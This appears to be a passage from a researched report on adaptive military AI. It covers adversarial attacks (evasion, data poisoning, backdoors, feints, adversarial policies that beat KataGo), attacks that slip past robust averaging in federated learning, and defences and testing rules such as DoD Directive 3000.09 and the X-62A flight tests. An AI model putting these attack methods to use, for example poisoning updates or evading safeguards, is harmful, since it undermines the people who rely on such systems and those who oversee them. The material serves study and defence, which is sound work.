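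The choice of search area creates a similar loop. Suppose two shipping lanes have the same number of mines, but the team searches the northern lane for nine days and the southern lane for one. It will find about nine times as many mines in the north. If it plans the next ten days based on where it found mines, it will again spend nine of them in the north, and the model will keep learning mostly from the northern seabed. Dividing the finds by the area searched corrects the estimate of where the mines are, but it doesn't supply the missing pictures of the southern seabed. The team therefore has to set aside some vehicle time for places where it expects to find little.

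## How an opponent can mislead a system that learns from it

An opponent can deliberately skew the data a model learns from by controlling part of what the model observes. This can also happen by accident, as when a team searches one shipping lane more than another and gives its model unbalanced data about the seabed.

### Four kinds of deception

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, the US standards institute, sets out terms for attacks on AI models. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, according to an OECD summary. Two of its categories, evasion and poisoning, apply directly to tactical models. A live opponent may also use feints and search systematically for a model's blind spots.

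Evasion means altering an input so that the model produces a wrong output. For example, netting might make the model classify a truck as a bush. The model's weights stay the same, and the error ends when the truck drives away.

Poisoning means placing misleading examples in the data a model learns from. The harm appears later, often on inputs nobody has altered, and lasts until engineers retrain the model or restore older weights.

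A feint is real behaviour that the opponent does not intend to keep up. The sensor records it correctly, but the system wrongly predicts what the opponent will do next.

An opponent can also try many strategies against the model, or a copy of it, and keep the ones that make it fail. Researchers call a strategy found this way an adversarial policy. Each of its actions may look ordinary, but together they lead the model into a situation it handles badly.

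| Method | Frozen model that only reacts | Frozen model with a memory | Model that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Works | Works | Works until training covers the trick |
| Poisoning | Only before approval | Only before approval | Possible at every update |
| Feints | Do not work | Work | Work |
| Search for blind spots | Works | Works | Works, but the blind spots may move |

Freezing the weights therefore removes only part of the danger. The radio that moves up one channel whenever it meets noise keeps no estimate for an opponent to distort, but an opponent who works out its rule can drive it onto any channel. A frozen model also stays the same while the opponent studies it, so a trick that works against it will still work months later.

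### Why fast adaptation makes deception cheap

Suppose an opponent's vehicles can take a northern or a southern track. Microphones count the vehicles on both, and a battery-powered system points its only camera at the track it expects the next vehicle to use. It keeps a running average of the share that goes north:

new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × observation

The observation is 1 when a vehicle takes the northern track and 0 when it takes the southern one. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the system adapts. The estimate starts at 0.1 because most traffic has gone south. The camera turns north when the estimate passes 0.5.

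The opponent now sends empty trucks north. With *a* = 0.1, the first truck raises the estimate to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. The next five raise it to 0.27, 0.34, 0.41, 0.47 and 0.52. After six trucks the camera turns north, and a real convoy can pass unseen in the south. After *n* trucks in a row, the estimate is 1 − 0.9(1 − *a*)ⁿ, which gives these results for other speeds:

| *a* | Northbound vehicles needed to pass 0.5 | Typical random error if 10% of traffic goes north |
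|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.07 |
| 0.02 | 30 | 0.03 |

The middle column applies to both feints and real changes, because the system receives the same observations in both cases. A system with a lower *a* needs more observations before it turns the camera, which makes it harder to fool but slower to respond to a real change. If the opponent moves all its traffic north for good, a system with *a* = 0.02 lets 30 vehicles pass first, while one with *a* = 0.1 lets six pass.

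A feint is worthwhile if the opponent gains more from it than it takes to carry out. Suppose each empty truck uses 1 unit of the opponent's resources and an unseen convoy is worth 10. The feint takes 6 trucks against the faster system, for a net gain of 4 units, and 30 against the slower one, for a net loss of 20. A system can also make feints more difficult by using evidence that is hard to fake. If its microphones can distinguish a loaded truck from an empty one, the opponent has to send real cargo the wrong way.

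### Weak players against superhuman Go programs

The best-known experiments on blind spots come from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

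Their adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The researchers could feed any position into KataGo's network and see the output, but they did not use its weights. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo.

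Wang and colleagues then repeated the search after adding a rule that prevented KataGo from passing early. The new adversary found a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring while KataGo misevaluated the danger. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, it lost 72% of games.

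The adversary beat KataGo, which beats the best humans, but it was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs. Its trick also worked against other strong Go programs, and people could learn it. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, from CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, recounts how Kellin Pelrine, an amateur and one of the researchers, beat KataGo in 2022.

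### Attempts to repair the Go programs

Researchers have tried several defences in the four years since those experiments. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In the first, KataGo's developer had added hand-made ring positions to its training. In the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. In the third, they trained a program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's network could.

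Each defence worked well against the adversaries that already existed. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defence | Games lost to earlier adversaries | Games lost to a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions | None to the original adversary | 56%, examining 65,536 positions per move |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81%, examining 512 positions; 4%, examining 4,096 |
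| Transformer network | 2.5%, examining 512 positions | 78%, examining 65,536 positions |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. They differ only slightly to a human, but KataGo's training on one version did not carry over reliably to the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because it may discourage exploration. Another adversary exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. That adversary won 91% of games, using 6% as much computing as was used to train the defended program.

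Looking further ahead often helped the defender. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research, reports that one adversary's win rate against a late 2023 version of KataGo fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo examined 16 times as many positions. A battery-powered device cannot easily search that much more, and if it searches less to save energy, it may have weaknesses that a larger computer would avoid.

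In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined transformer layers with the older kind. They played 720 games against the original adversary, from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The combined network lost to the attack 23.91% of the time, compared with 70.44% for a network without transformer layers. This suggests that better networks may help, but they did not train a new adversary against the combined network. The pure transformer that Tseng and colleagues tested also resisted the original adversary, but it lost most of its games to one trained specifically against it.

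KataGo's developers released their first transformer models in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in late August. They describe the new models as stronger and more efficient, but that claim is about average play. It is still an open question whether a newly trained adversary can beat them with a ring.

The same pattern has appeared outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied programs that identify errors in quantum computers. Retraining cut an attacking program's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2% but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak spot.

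These results favour an attacker who can adapt. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Resisting a known attack therefore takes comparatively little computing, but the defender has to find the attack first. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against larger populations of opponents, or updating the program while an adversary is still probing it. They tested neither idea. Updating during probing would also turn a frozen model into one that learns from its opponent, which would expose it to poisoning and feints.

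### Poisoned updates

Much recent research on poisoning concerns continual learning, in which a model trains on one task after another, as a mine detector might when it moves from one seabed to the next. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who could alter the data for only one task and had no access to the model or to any other task.

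The researchers degraded the pictures with standard effects such as blur and left the labels correct. When a network trained on all ten classes of a picture collection at once, degrading the pictures of some classes did not affect the others. When it learned the classes in five stages, degrading the pictures in one stage also reduced its accuracy on classes from earlier and later stages. The networks used methods that store no old examples, including elastic weight consolidation, so they had no clean pictures from earlier stages to retrain on. A dirty lens or a tilted sonar might do similar damage without an opponent's involvement.

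Replaying old examples protects against forgetting, but it gives an insider something else to manipulate. In *Amnesia*, Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026) studied an attacker who could change only which stored examples the model rehearsed, not the pictures, labels, weights or total amount of replay. Because that total was fixed, rehearsing one class more meant rehearsing others less. The attack consistently lowered final accuracy on four image benchmarks and with four replay methods. One version largely escaped checks on the mix of classes, while a more damaging version was easier to notice.

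Poisoned data can also keep affecting a model after the update that introduced it. Sharshar and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning about 4% of the data created a lasting backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model make an error the attacker chose. If some of the poisoned examples enter the replay store, the model trains on them again at each update.

In federated learning, an attacker who controls a site can falsify the update directly instead of tampering with the training data. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof that no weighted average can withstand even one site that sends arbitrary values, because a large enough false value can move the average anywhere.

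Attackers don't need to coordinate. *XFED* (2026) tested malicious participants that worked separately and made up between 1% and 30% of the total. The damage grew with their share, and plain averaging did little to limit it. One test had 10,000 participants and randomly selected 1% of them for each round. If 1% of the participants were malicious, those 100 would supply an average of one update per round, and more than a third of the rounds would contain no malicious updates.

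### Checking the data

The most direct defence is to check data before a model learns from it, as Smack says it does. But the usual checks look for a few odd examples among many good ones. Pawlak and colleagues point out that an attacker may control all of a small update, leaving no good examples for comparison. People who checked only the labels would also have missed the team's blurred pictures, because the labels were correct.

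Checking only that the records are true will not expose a feint, because the empty trucks really did drive north. An analyst would have to work out why they went there, which requires other intelligence and takes time.

The main drawbacks are the delay while people review the data and the loss of information. A strict filter may discard the most useful data, because a new type of mine looks unusual for the same reason a planted example does.

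### Robust averaging

Robust averaging limits the influence of extreme updates. Suppose five mine-hunting sites each send the echo strength above which their model should raise an alarm. Four send 0.38, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42, and the fifth, which an opponent has captured, sends 5.0. The plain average is 1.32, which would silence most alarms. The median, or middle value, is 0.41. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, also gives 0.41. A third method, Krum, selects an update that is close to many of the others.

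Using the median can also discard correct values from honest sites with unusual data. If the fifth site is not captured but searches a rocky seabed where 0.8 is the right value, the median is still 0.41, and the coordinator loses its only information about rock.

Attackers can also stay inside the normal range. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks designed to pass these defences, some by making only small changes. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) measured the effect in systems that add random noise to protect each site's data. With a trimmed mean, attackers who controlled 15% of the participants raised the error rate on handwritten digits to as much as 90%, the same as random guessing. A version of Krum resisted attack better in some tests, where attackers needed 20–25% of the participants,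 but in others the model began to fail at 10–15%. The added noise may have helped the attackers hide, so the thresholds could be higher without it.

The coordinator can instead test each update on data it trusts. *GuardFed* notes that such methods resist attacks better than purely statistical ones but usually need a clean, carefully chosen test set. A unit that has just encountered a new kind of mine probably doesn't have one for that mine.

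### Limiting or reversing an update

Limiting the size of each update makes an opponent work longer for the same effect. If the camera system may move its estimate by at most 0.02 per vehicle, the opponent needs 21 empty trucks instead of six, even with *a* = 0.1. But the system also needs 21 vehicles to recognise a real change.

For larger models, Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the weights before each task and measuring how much training on that task changes the network's internal activations. If the change exceeds a threshold set on a clean task, the system restores the old weights and skips the new data. The method needs a task known to be clean, and it can reject a good update when the world has changed sharply.

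False alarms matter because most updates are clean. Pawlak and colleagues evaluated their detector on a stream in which 8% of tasks were poisoned. Suppose 8% of 1,000 updates are poisoned, and a detector rejects 90% of the poisoned updates and 10% of the clean ones. It would reject 72 of the 80 poisoned updates and 92 of the 920 clean ones, so more than half of the rejected updates would be clean.

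*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) examines a related defence, which checks each task against another. It proves that learning still converges if poisoned tasks become an ever smaller share of the total. For example, the share would fall from 10% to 1% if 10 of the first 100 tasks and 100 of the first 10,000 were poisoned. The proof would not cover an enemy who poisons one task in ten throughout a war, because the share would stay at 10%.

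### Randomised behaviour

Randomizing which track the camera watches can reduce what an opponent gains from a feint. Suppose the camera watches the track with the higher expected traffic three-quarters of the time and the other track one-quarter of the time. Without a feint, a southern convoy has a 25% chance of passing unseen, worth 2.5 units to the opponent. A successful feint raises that chance to 75%, worth 7.5 units. The feint now adds only 5 units but still uses 6, so the opponent is better off without it.

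Because it chooses at random, the camera misses a quarter of the vehicles on the track it correctly expects them to use. Random choices also make the system harder for its own side to predict and to test, since testers can no longer tell from a single run what it will do next time. The argument for this defence comes from game theory, and the calculation works only if the defender knows roughly what the opponent stands to gain and lose. A risk budget like Li and Huang's has the same limitation.

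### Holding back some adaptations

An opponent can't study a response it has never seen. Armed forces already hold back some radar and radio settings in peacetime, known as wartime reserve modes. A unit could likewise hold back a second set of weights, or a few responses, for an important operation.

The Go experiments give this idea indirect and mixed support. The adversaries were most effective when they could train against the exact program they would face. But the original adversary also won some games against programs it had never trained against, probably because all these programs had been trained by the same method. A reserve model trained in the same simulator as the ordinary one may similarly share its weaknesses.

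A force that holds back a response can't use it in the meantime and gets little operational data on how well it works. The response also loses its value once the enemy captures a device that contains it, so a reserve model is safest stored away from the front. But a unit without a link can't access it there.

### An opponent with little access and few attempts

Laboratory attackers usually have advantages that an enemy lacks. The Go researchers could query a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, knew at once whether they had won, and used up to 14% as much computing as KataGo's training, or about 2,000 days on one graphics processor. An enemy who meets a radio 20 times, and can't tell whether the radio's messages got through, is in a much weaker position. If each new trick has a 1% chance of working, an enemy with 20 attempts has an 18% chance of finding one that works.

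An enemy who captures a device can test attacks on it without the other side seeing the failures, and 500 attempts raise the chance of success above 99%. The enemy might also buy the same commercial component or build a similar model. A laboratory may need months to find a weakness, but using it in the field could take one attempt, particularly if the trick is simple enough for a soldier to learn, as a Go player learned the ring attack.

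Poisoning a small network can require far fewer captured devices than poisoning a large one. Fifteen per cent of 10,000 phones is 1,500, more than most attackers could control. In a network of five mine-hunting bases, one captured base is 20%, which is above some of the thresholds at which robust averaging failed. Guards and secure links make a base much harder to take over than a phone, but they don't stop the enemy from planting misleading objects on the seabed that an uncompromised base then records.

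Feints require less access than the other methods. The opponent needs only to guess roughly how the system responds and be willing to spend resources on false signals, without seeing the weights or entering the training pipeline. Public measurements on military systems are also scarcer for feints than for the other methods, so the running-average example shows the direction of the trade-off but not how many feints a real system would withstand.

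## Testing a system that keeps changing

A test supports a claim about one version of a system under the conditions tested. If a mine detector finds 95 of 100 dummy mines on sand, that is evidence of how the same version will do on similar sand. It is weak evidence of how that version will do on rock, and weaker still of how next week's version will do, because new weights can change how the detector classifies any image.

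How much testing a system needs depends on how it adapts. Testers can add to a frozen model's test record for years. The record also remains valid for a frozen model with a memory, but that model's answers depend on earlier inputs, so testers have to try whole sequences. If interference can hit one of four channels each second, a radio with a ten-second memory can store 4¹⁰ different sequences, or just over a million. Retraining starts a new test record with every update, and online learning starts one every time the weights change.

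### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose testers want to show that a system fails in fewer than 1% of runs. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the testers need enough runs that a system with a failure rate of 1% would have at most a 5% chance of getting through:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

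With *p* = 0.01, this gives 298.1, so the testers need 299 runs. Stricter claims cost far more, and weekly updates multiply the cost by 52:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Runs without a failure | Runs a year with weekly updates |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in under 5% of runs | 59 | 3,068 |
| Fails in under 1% of runs | 299 | 15,548 |
| Fails in under 0.1% of runs | 2,995 | 155,740 |

If each run takes half an hour, 15,548 runs fill more than 21 hours of every day of the year.

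The test also rejects some good versions. A version that fails once in 1,000 runs has a tenth of the failure rate that a 1% limit allows, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. The testers could allow one failure, but would then need 473 runs. Some bad versions also pass. If all 52 versions in a year had a failure rate of exactly 1%, two or three would probably pass.

Independent results are hard to get in the field. Suppose testers do about 30 runs at each of ten sites, and the system either works on every run at a site or fails on every run there. The report may list 300 runs, but the testers have only ten independent results. If the system works at all ten sites, those results support a failure rate below 26%.

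### When the opponent chooses the conditions

The calculation also assumes that the test runs are a random sample of the conditions in use. Suppose a detector misses every mine that lies against a rock ledge and finds all the others. If 0.5% of the mines in the test lie against a ledge, its failure rate is 0.5%, which meets the 1% limit. An opponent who discovers the weakness can put every mine against a ledge and raise the failure rate to 100%. Adding more random runs to the test would only make the 0.5% estimate more precise.

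KataGo had a far better record than most military systems will ever have, and it still lost over 97% of its games to a program trained to beat it. Testers therefore need to search for weaknesses as well as sampling conditions. A group that plays the enemy in this search is called a red team. If the red team finds nothing, no formula like the one above can turn that result into a failure rate. The result depends on the team's skill, time and access, and an update may introduce a weakness that the last search could not have found.

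DARPA's SABER programme aims to give the Pentagon operational red teams, which would attack AI-enabled battlefield systems under realistic conditions instead of testing a model alone in a laboratory. The programme has no widely reported results so far. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), written for government test teams, recommends adversarial testing but acknowledges that testers' assumptions about an adversary may not match the real adversary.

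### Repeating old tests

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. Running it on stored recordings takes computing time instead of days at sea. It would catch the failure described earlier, in which a mine detector no longer recognized its old mine after engineers retrained it on rocks, provided the recordings included that mine.

Comparing two versions can also reduce the need for labelling. If the new version gets a case wrong, either the old version also gets it wrong or the two disagree. The new failure rate therefore can't exceed the old failure rate plus the rate of disagreement. Suppose 299 runs have put the old version's failure rate below 1%, and the two versions then give the same answer on 2,995 new, unlabelled recordings from the same conditions. The disagreement rate is below 0.1%, so the new version's failure rate is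 below 1.1%.

This works only for small changes. If engineers retrain a model to recognise a new mine, its outputs have to differ from the old version's in some cases, and specialists must check those cases. The allowance also grows with each update, reaching 2% after ten. Each of the 11 claims in that chain has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the guaranteed confidence in the total falls from 95% to 45%. The team needs a full new test long before then. The argument also doesn't hold for a radio, because its choice of channel affects its later inputs, so the two versions soon receive different inputs.

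Test scores become less reliable as engineers reuse the same test set to choose between models. Suppose engineers train 20 models that are all 90% accurate and choose the one that does best on 200 test images. If the models' errors are unrelated, the winner will score about 94%, although it is no better than the others. Its next score on fresh images will probably be near 90%.

Engineers can also limit testing by separating safety-critical software from the rest, which the Department of Defense calls code isolation. The department says testers can then give a change outside the critical part a quick, limited test. A new map display on a drone would qualify if it can't affect the flight controls. Isolation doesn't reduce the testing needed when the model that recognises targets changes.

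### Simulation and fewer test points

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, including dangerous ones, but testers have to check its results against field trials. Suppose the simulator estimates that a system fails 1% of the time, and 50 field trials produce no failures. If the real rate were 3%, there would still be a 22% chance of seeing no failures in 50 trials, so the field trials do little to confirm the simulator's estimate.

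Measurements give testers more information than pass/fail results. If the simulator predicts that a camera will detect trucks at 400 metres, and the average in the field is 310 metres, a few trials may be enough to expose the error. Even when the simulator matches the field results well, the match covers only the conditions that testers compared. An updated policy may lead the system into situations where nobody has checked the simulator, and the simulated enemy's behaviour is still a guess.

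The other difficulty is the number of possible situations. The Pentagon's September guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, clutter, threats and friendly forces could easily combine into billions or trillions of cases. Combinatorial testing needs fewer runs because it covers every small combination of conditions, such as every pair, rather than every complete case. Ten conditions with three settings each produce 59,049 complete cases but only 405 pairs of settings. Each run covers 45 pairs, and a good plan covers all 405 in about 15 runs. Such a plan can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as rock, a strong current and a tilted sonar.

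DARPA's CyPhER Forge programme aims to characterise a system with fewer test points, the specific conditions that a test team tries. It too has no widely reported results. For models that learn from data, however, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) warns that test points may need to be denser and more widely spread than the usual planning methods would place them, because such models can react sharply to small changes. Engineers can use a physical law to estimate a wing's lift between two tested speeds, but no comparable theory predicts what a network will do between two tested pictures. A method would have to predict failures at points the testers held back, and do so again after an update, to show that it has solved this problem.

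### Approving a range of changes in advance

An authority could approve a range of versions, so that engineers can make changes within it without a new approval. Suppose a mine detector raises an alarm when an echo is stronger than a threshold, which the team wants to set anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. Raising the threshold can only reduce both detections and false alarms. Testers can therefore measure false alarms at 0.4 and missed mines at 0.8, and no setting in between will produce more of either.

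With network weights, setting a separate range for each one can allow combinations that fail. The detector in the forgetting example found the mine with its echo weight *w*₁ at 1 and its shadow weight *w*₂ at 0, and also with the two values swapped. If an authority therefore let each weight vary between 0 and 1, it would also allow *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 0, where the detector finds nothing.

A limit on behaviour is more useful. The authority could allow any update after which the vehicle finds at least 90% of a fixed set of mines, raises no more than a set number of false alarms and keeps the same speed and search area. This speeds up approval, but each update still has to pass those tests, and they don't prove how the vehicle will behave in other conditions.

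### Testing the update procedure

Testers can also examine the update procedure itself. They give it data from past or simulated missions, let it retrain the model, and check whether it produces an acceptable version or correctly rejects a bad one. If it succeeds in every one of 59 independent trials, they can claim with 95% confidence that it goes wrong less than 5% of the time.

The team also has to test each version to decide whether it is acceptable. At 299 runs per version, 59 versions need 17,641 runs, more than a year of weekly tests. The team would normally do most of these runs in simulation, and would repeat the exercise only after changing the procedure. Some of the trials should include mislabelled images, a missing region and poisoned data.

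The result applies to future updates only if their data resembles the data in the trials, which an enemy may try to prevent by planting examples. A 5% limit on bad updates also allows two or three a year if the system updates weekly. This is the only approach described here that addresses online learning directly, because it tests the learning rule, which stays fixed while the weights change. However, testers would have to try the rule on long and varied sequences of experience.

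### Formal methods

Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property. Suppose one unit of a network calculates the larger of 0 and 2*x* − *y*, where *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and *y* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output can't be lower than 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 or higher than 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. Software can calculate such limits layer by layer, but with simple versions of the method they become too wide to be useful in a deep network.

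The February guidebook reports that a tool called Neurify verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. It also notes that most formal methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. A proof about a model may therefore not cover the quantised copy that runs on a small device.

A proof also needs a precise statement of what to prove. Engineers can state that a radio must never exceed a certain transmission power, but they have no formula for "looks like a mine", which is why they use a trained model. Proofs are therefore better for checking fixed limits on an adaptive system than for checking the quality of its judgement. Each new set of weights also needs its own proof, though software may produce it automatically.

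### Monitoring after release

Some failures are so rare that only years of use will reveal them. The Department of Defense therefore recommends continuing to test systems after acceptance, using logs, operator feedback and red teams.

Frequent updates leave little time to learn from use. A unit that uses a system 20 times a week and replaces the model weekly collects 20 results per version. If none is a failure, the results support a failure rate below 14%. A fleet of 100 such units would collect 2,000 results and support a rate below 0.15%, provided all of them ran the same version under independent conditions. But monitoring captures only the failures that someone notices, and a missed mine usually leaves no entry in the log. Monitoring also reveals faults only after the system has gone into service.

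### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon is now reviewing, deals with testing mainly in its Section 3. The Department of Defense uses two broad terms there. Verification and validation, or V&V, checks that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. Test and evaluation, or T&E, measures how it performs. These are the clauses that bear most directly on change:

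| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1.2.a(1)(a) | Testing and training must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| 3.a | Testing must include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", and must check that any AI is robust |
| 3.b | Testers must confirm that the "autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data" |
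| 3.c | After the initial operational test, "any further changes to the system will undergo appropriate V&V and T&E", which must confirm that the main safety functions still work as well as before |
| 3.c(2) | At the direction of the operational test office, DOT&E, each new or revised operating state needs additional testing, and a change in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system |
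| 3.d | The service that owns the weapon must monitor whether changes in its design or surroundings call for more testing |
| 1.2.c(2) and 4.1.a | For autonomous weapons that need approval by senior officials, changes that "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, and fall outside its scope, need a new review |

The directive refers to "AI capabilities" but never uses the term "machine learning", and it has no separate rule for a weapon that changes its own weights. Clause 3.c covers "any" change, so new weights fall under it, but the word "appropriate" does not specify how much testing is needed. The clause's stated purpose is to protect safety features, so an update that made a weapon less effective without making it less safe might satisfy it.

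The rule on operating states fits conventional software better than a trained model. A sensor might have sleep, watch and track states. Retraining can change what it recognises in all three without adding a state or a transition between states. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", which might be broad enough to include the model's weights. On that reading, every update would create a new state, and DOT&E could require extra testing each time.

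The directive's clauses on senior review come closest to approving a range of changes in advance. A change to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures can remain under the old approval if it does not differ "substantially" from what the officials approved, but the directive gives no number for that word. Because expected countermeasures are on the list, an enemy who adopts a new one may trigger a new review even if the weapon's software stays the same.

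The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the testing rules in Section 3. None of these clauses covers the four-channel radio or an unarmed mine-hunting vehicle, because neither is a weapon.

### The test manual and the guidebooks

In December 2024, the Department of Defense issued more detailed rules in Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). The manual applies to AI-enabled systems, armed or not. A test plan must state when, how and how often engineers train the model, including any training during the tests, and which regression tests follow. Testers must also track model and data versions, detect shifts in the data, and support returning to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem.

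The manual requires a separate set of test data that developers never see, so that they cannot tune a model to its test. This set must contain both familiar and unfamiliar examples, and testers may add to it over time. If a model has been compressed for a particular device, the evaluation must consider the effects of compression. That rule would help expose losses on rare classes like those in Ahmed and Abbas's plant model, but only if testers score the rare classes separately. Under the manual, the amount of testing depends on assessments of risk.

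The manual also leaves a large gap because it "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". DOT&E intends to update it when test procedures for these types mature. For now, it covers a mine detector trained on labelled images but not a policy that learned by playing against simulated opponents, although adaptive opponents are the main reason for training such a policy.

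The two guidebooks from 2025 offer advice on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. According to the February guidebook, continuous retraining means that "fixed test configurations are a thing of the past", and an evaluation must be useful beyond the version tested. It recommends keeping test teams and equipment after a system enters service, but the Pentagon's later cuts to test staff make this harder. The guidebook leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to a future edition.

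The September guidebook calls online learning "dynamic learning". Test results for such a system "provide only a snapshot", because its abilities change as it adapts. In the guidebook's example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable, but testers would have to find out what the vehicle now does on other brown ground. Everyday experience could also make a system forget its training for rare, important situations. The Department of Defense also sees a risk that an enemy may exploit a system that doesn't adapt, and that excessive testing may delay one that can adapt.

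Both guidebooks recommend combining different kinds of evidence in a structured argument, which the September one calls an assurance case. A team might claim that this week's version of a mine detector is fit for use on rock, and support the claim with regression tests, a field trial and a limit on how far the new version differs from the last. The team also lists what could defeat the claim, such as a type of rock missing from the data. When the model changes, the team can see which parts of the argument need new evidence. It still has to judge how much confidence the whole argument deserves, which the September guidebook acknowledges is difficult.

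None of these documents fully covers Smack's planning software Omega, for example. The manual does not cover reinforcement learning, which Omega uses, and the September guidebook excludes tools that help people make decisions but do not act physically. The February guidebook would cover Omega, but it has little detail on the learning method.

Following written guidance also takes people and equipment. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the US Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing, acquiring and sustaining AI. The committee was certain that models in service would meet conditions missing from their training data. Commercial retraining tools mostly assume a fast, constant connection, and the committee knew of no off-the-shelf product that met the Air Force's needs. It concluded that units at the front would probably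 need some computers of their own and people trained to retrain and retest models. It also judged, in the report's summary, that the Air Force could not at that time successfully incorporate AI into its systems. That judgment is three years old and predates both guidebooks.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's AI centre, has proposed something similar for wartime. In *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he says updates may come within hours or days and cannot always go back to a central test site. He suggests each unit might have a specially qualified tester. This tester could run regression tests and check a few local cases, but would seldom have time for 299 field runs.

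### The X-62A fighter tests

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme is the best-known public case of flight tests with changing AI software. It used the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. The software first flew the aircraft over several days in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In September 2023, it flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, a speed at which an aircraft covers that distance in just over a second.

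Officials reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) both give the line count, which averages almost 4,800 per flight but doesn't show how much of the change was in the learned models. Engineers sometimes loaded new software while the aircraft was in the air, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could update the software with data from one flight and fly it again within hours.

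The official credited this speed to the aircraft's safety trip system. Safety pilots on board could also switch off the AI independently. The team therefore did not have to prove that each new version was safe by itself, as long as the pilots and the trip system could stop it in time. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a run-time safety filter on the same aircraft completed all 14 test points with a human pilot at the controls.

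Twenty-one flights without a failure would not establish a low failure rate. Even if the software had stayed the same and the flights were independent, they would support only a rate below 14% per flight. But the programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, told Defense News that its purpose was to show that the team could test such software safely. Officials declined to say how often the AI beat the human pilot. The Pentagon said the tests went ahead "in advance of formal verification methods" for this kind of software.

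The flights also did not test adaptation to a real enemy. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a military test pilot, notes that the X-62A lacked real-world sensors, contested surroundings and uncooperative adversaries. The human opponent was trying to win but had to follow the rules of a planned test.

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said that many novel behaviours that excited the developers in simulation gave test pilots reason to switch off the autonomy and end the test, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The official accounts leave this problem out. Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Both accounts could be true if Wallin meant earlier flights, but he didn't specify which ones, and his account is second-hand.

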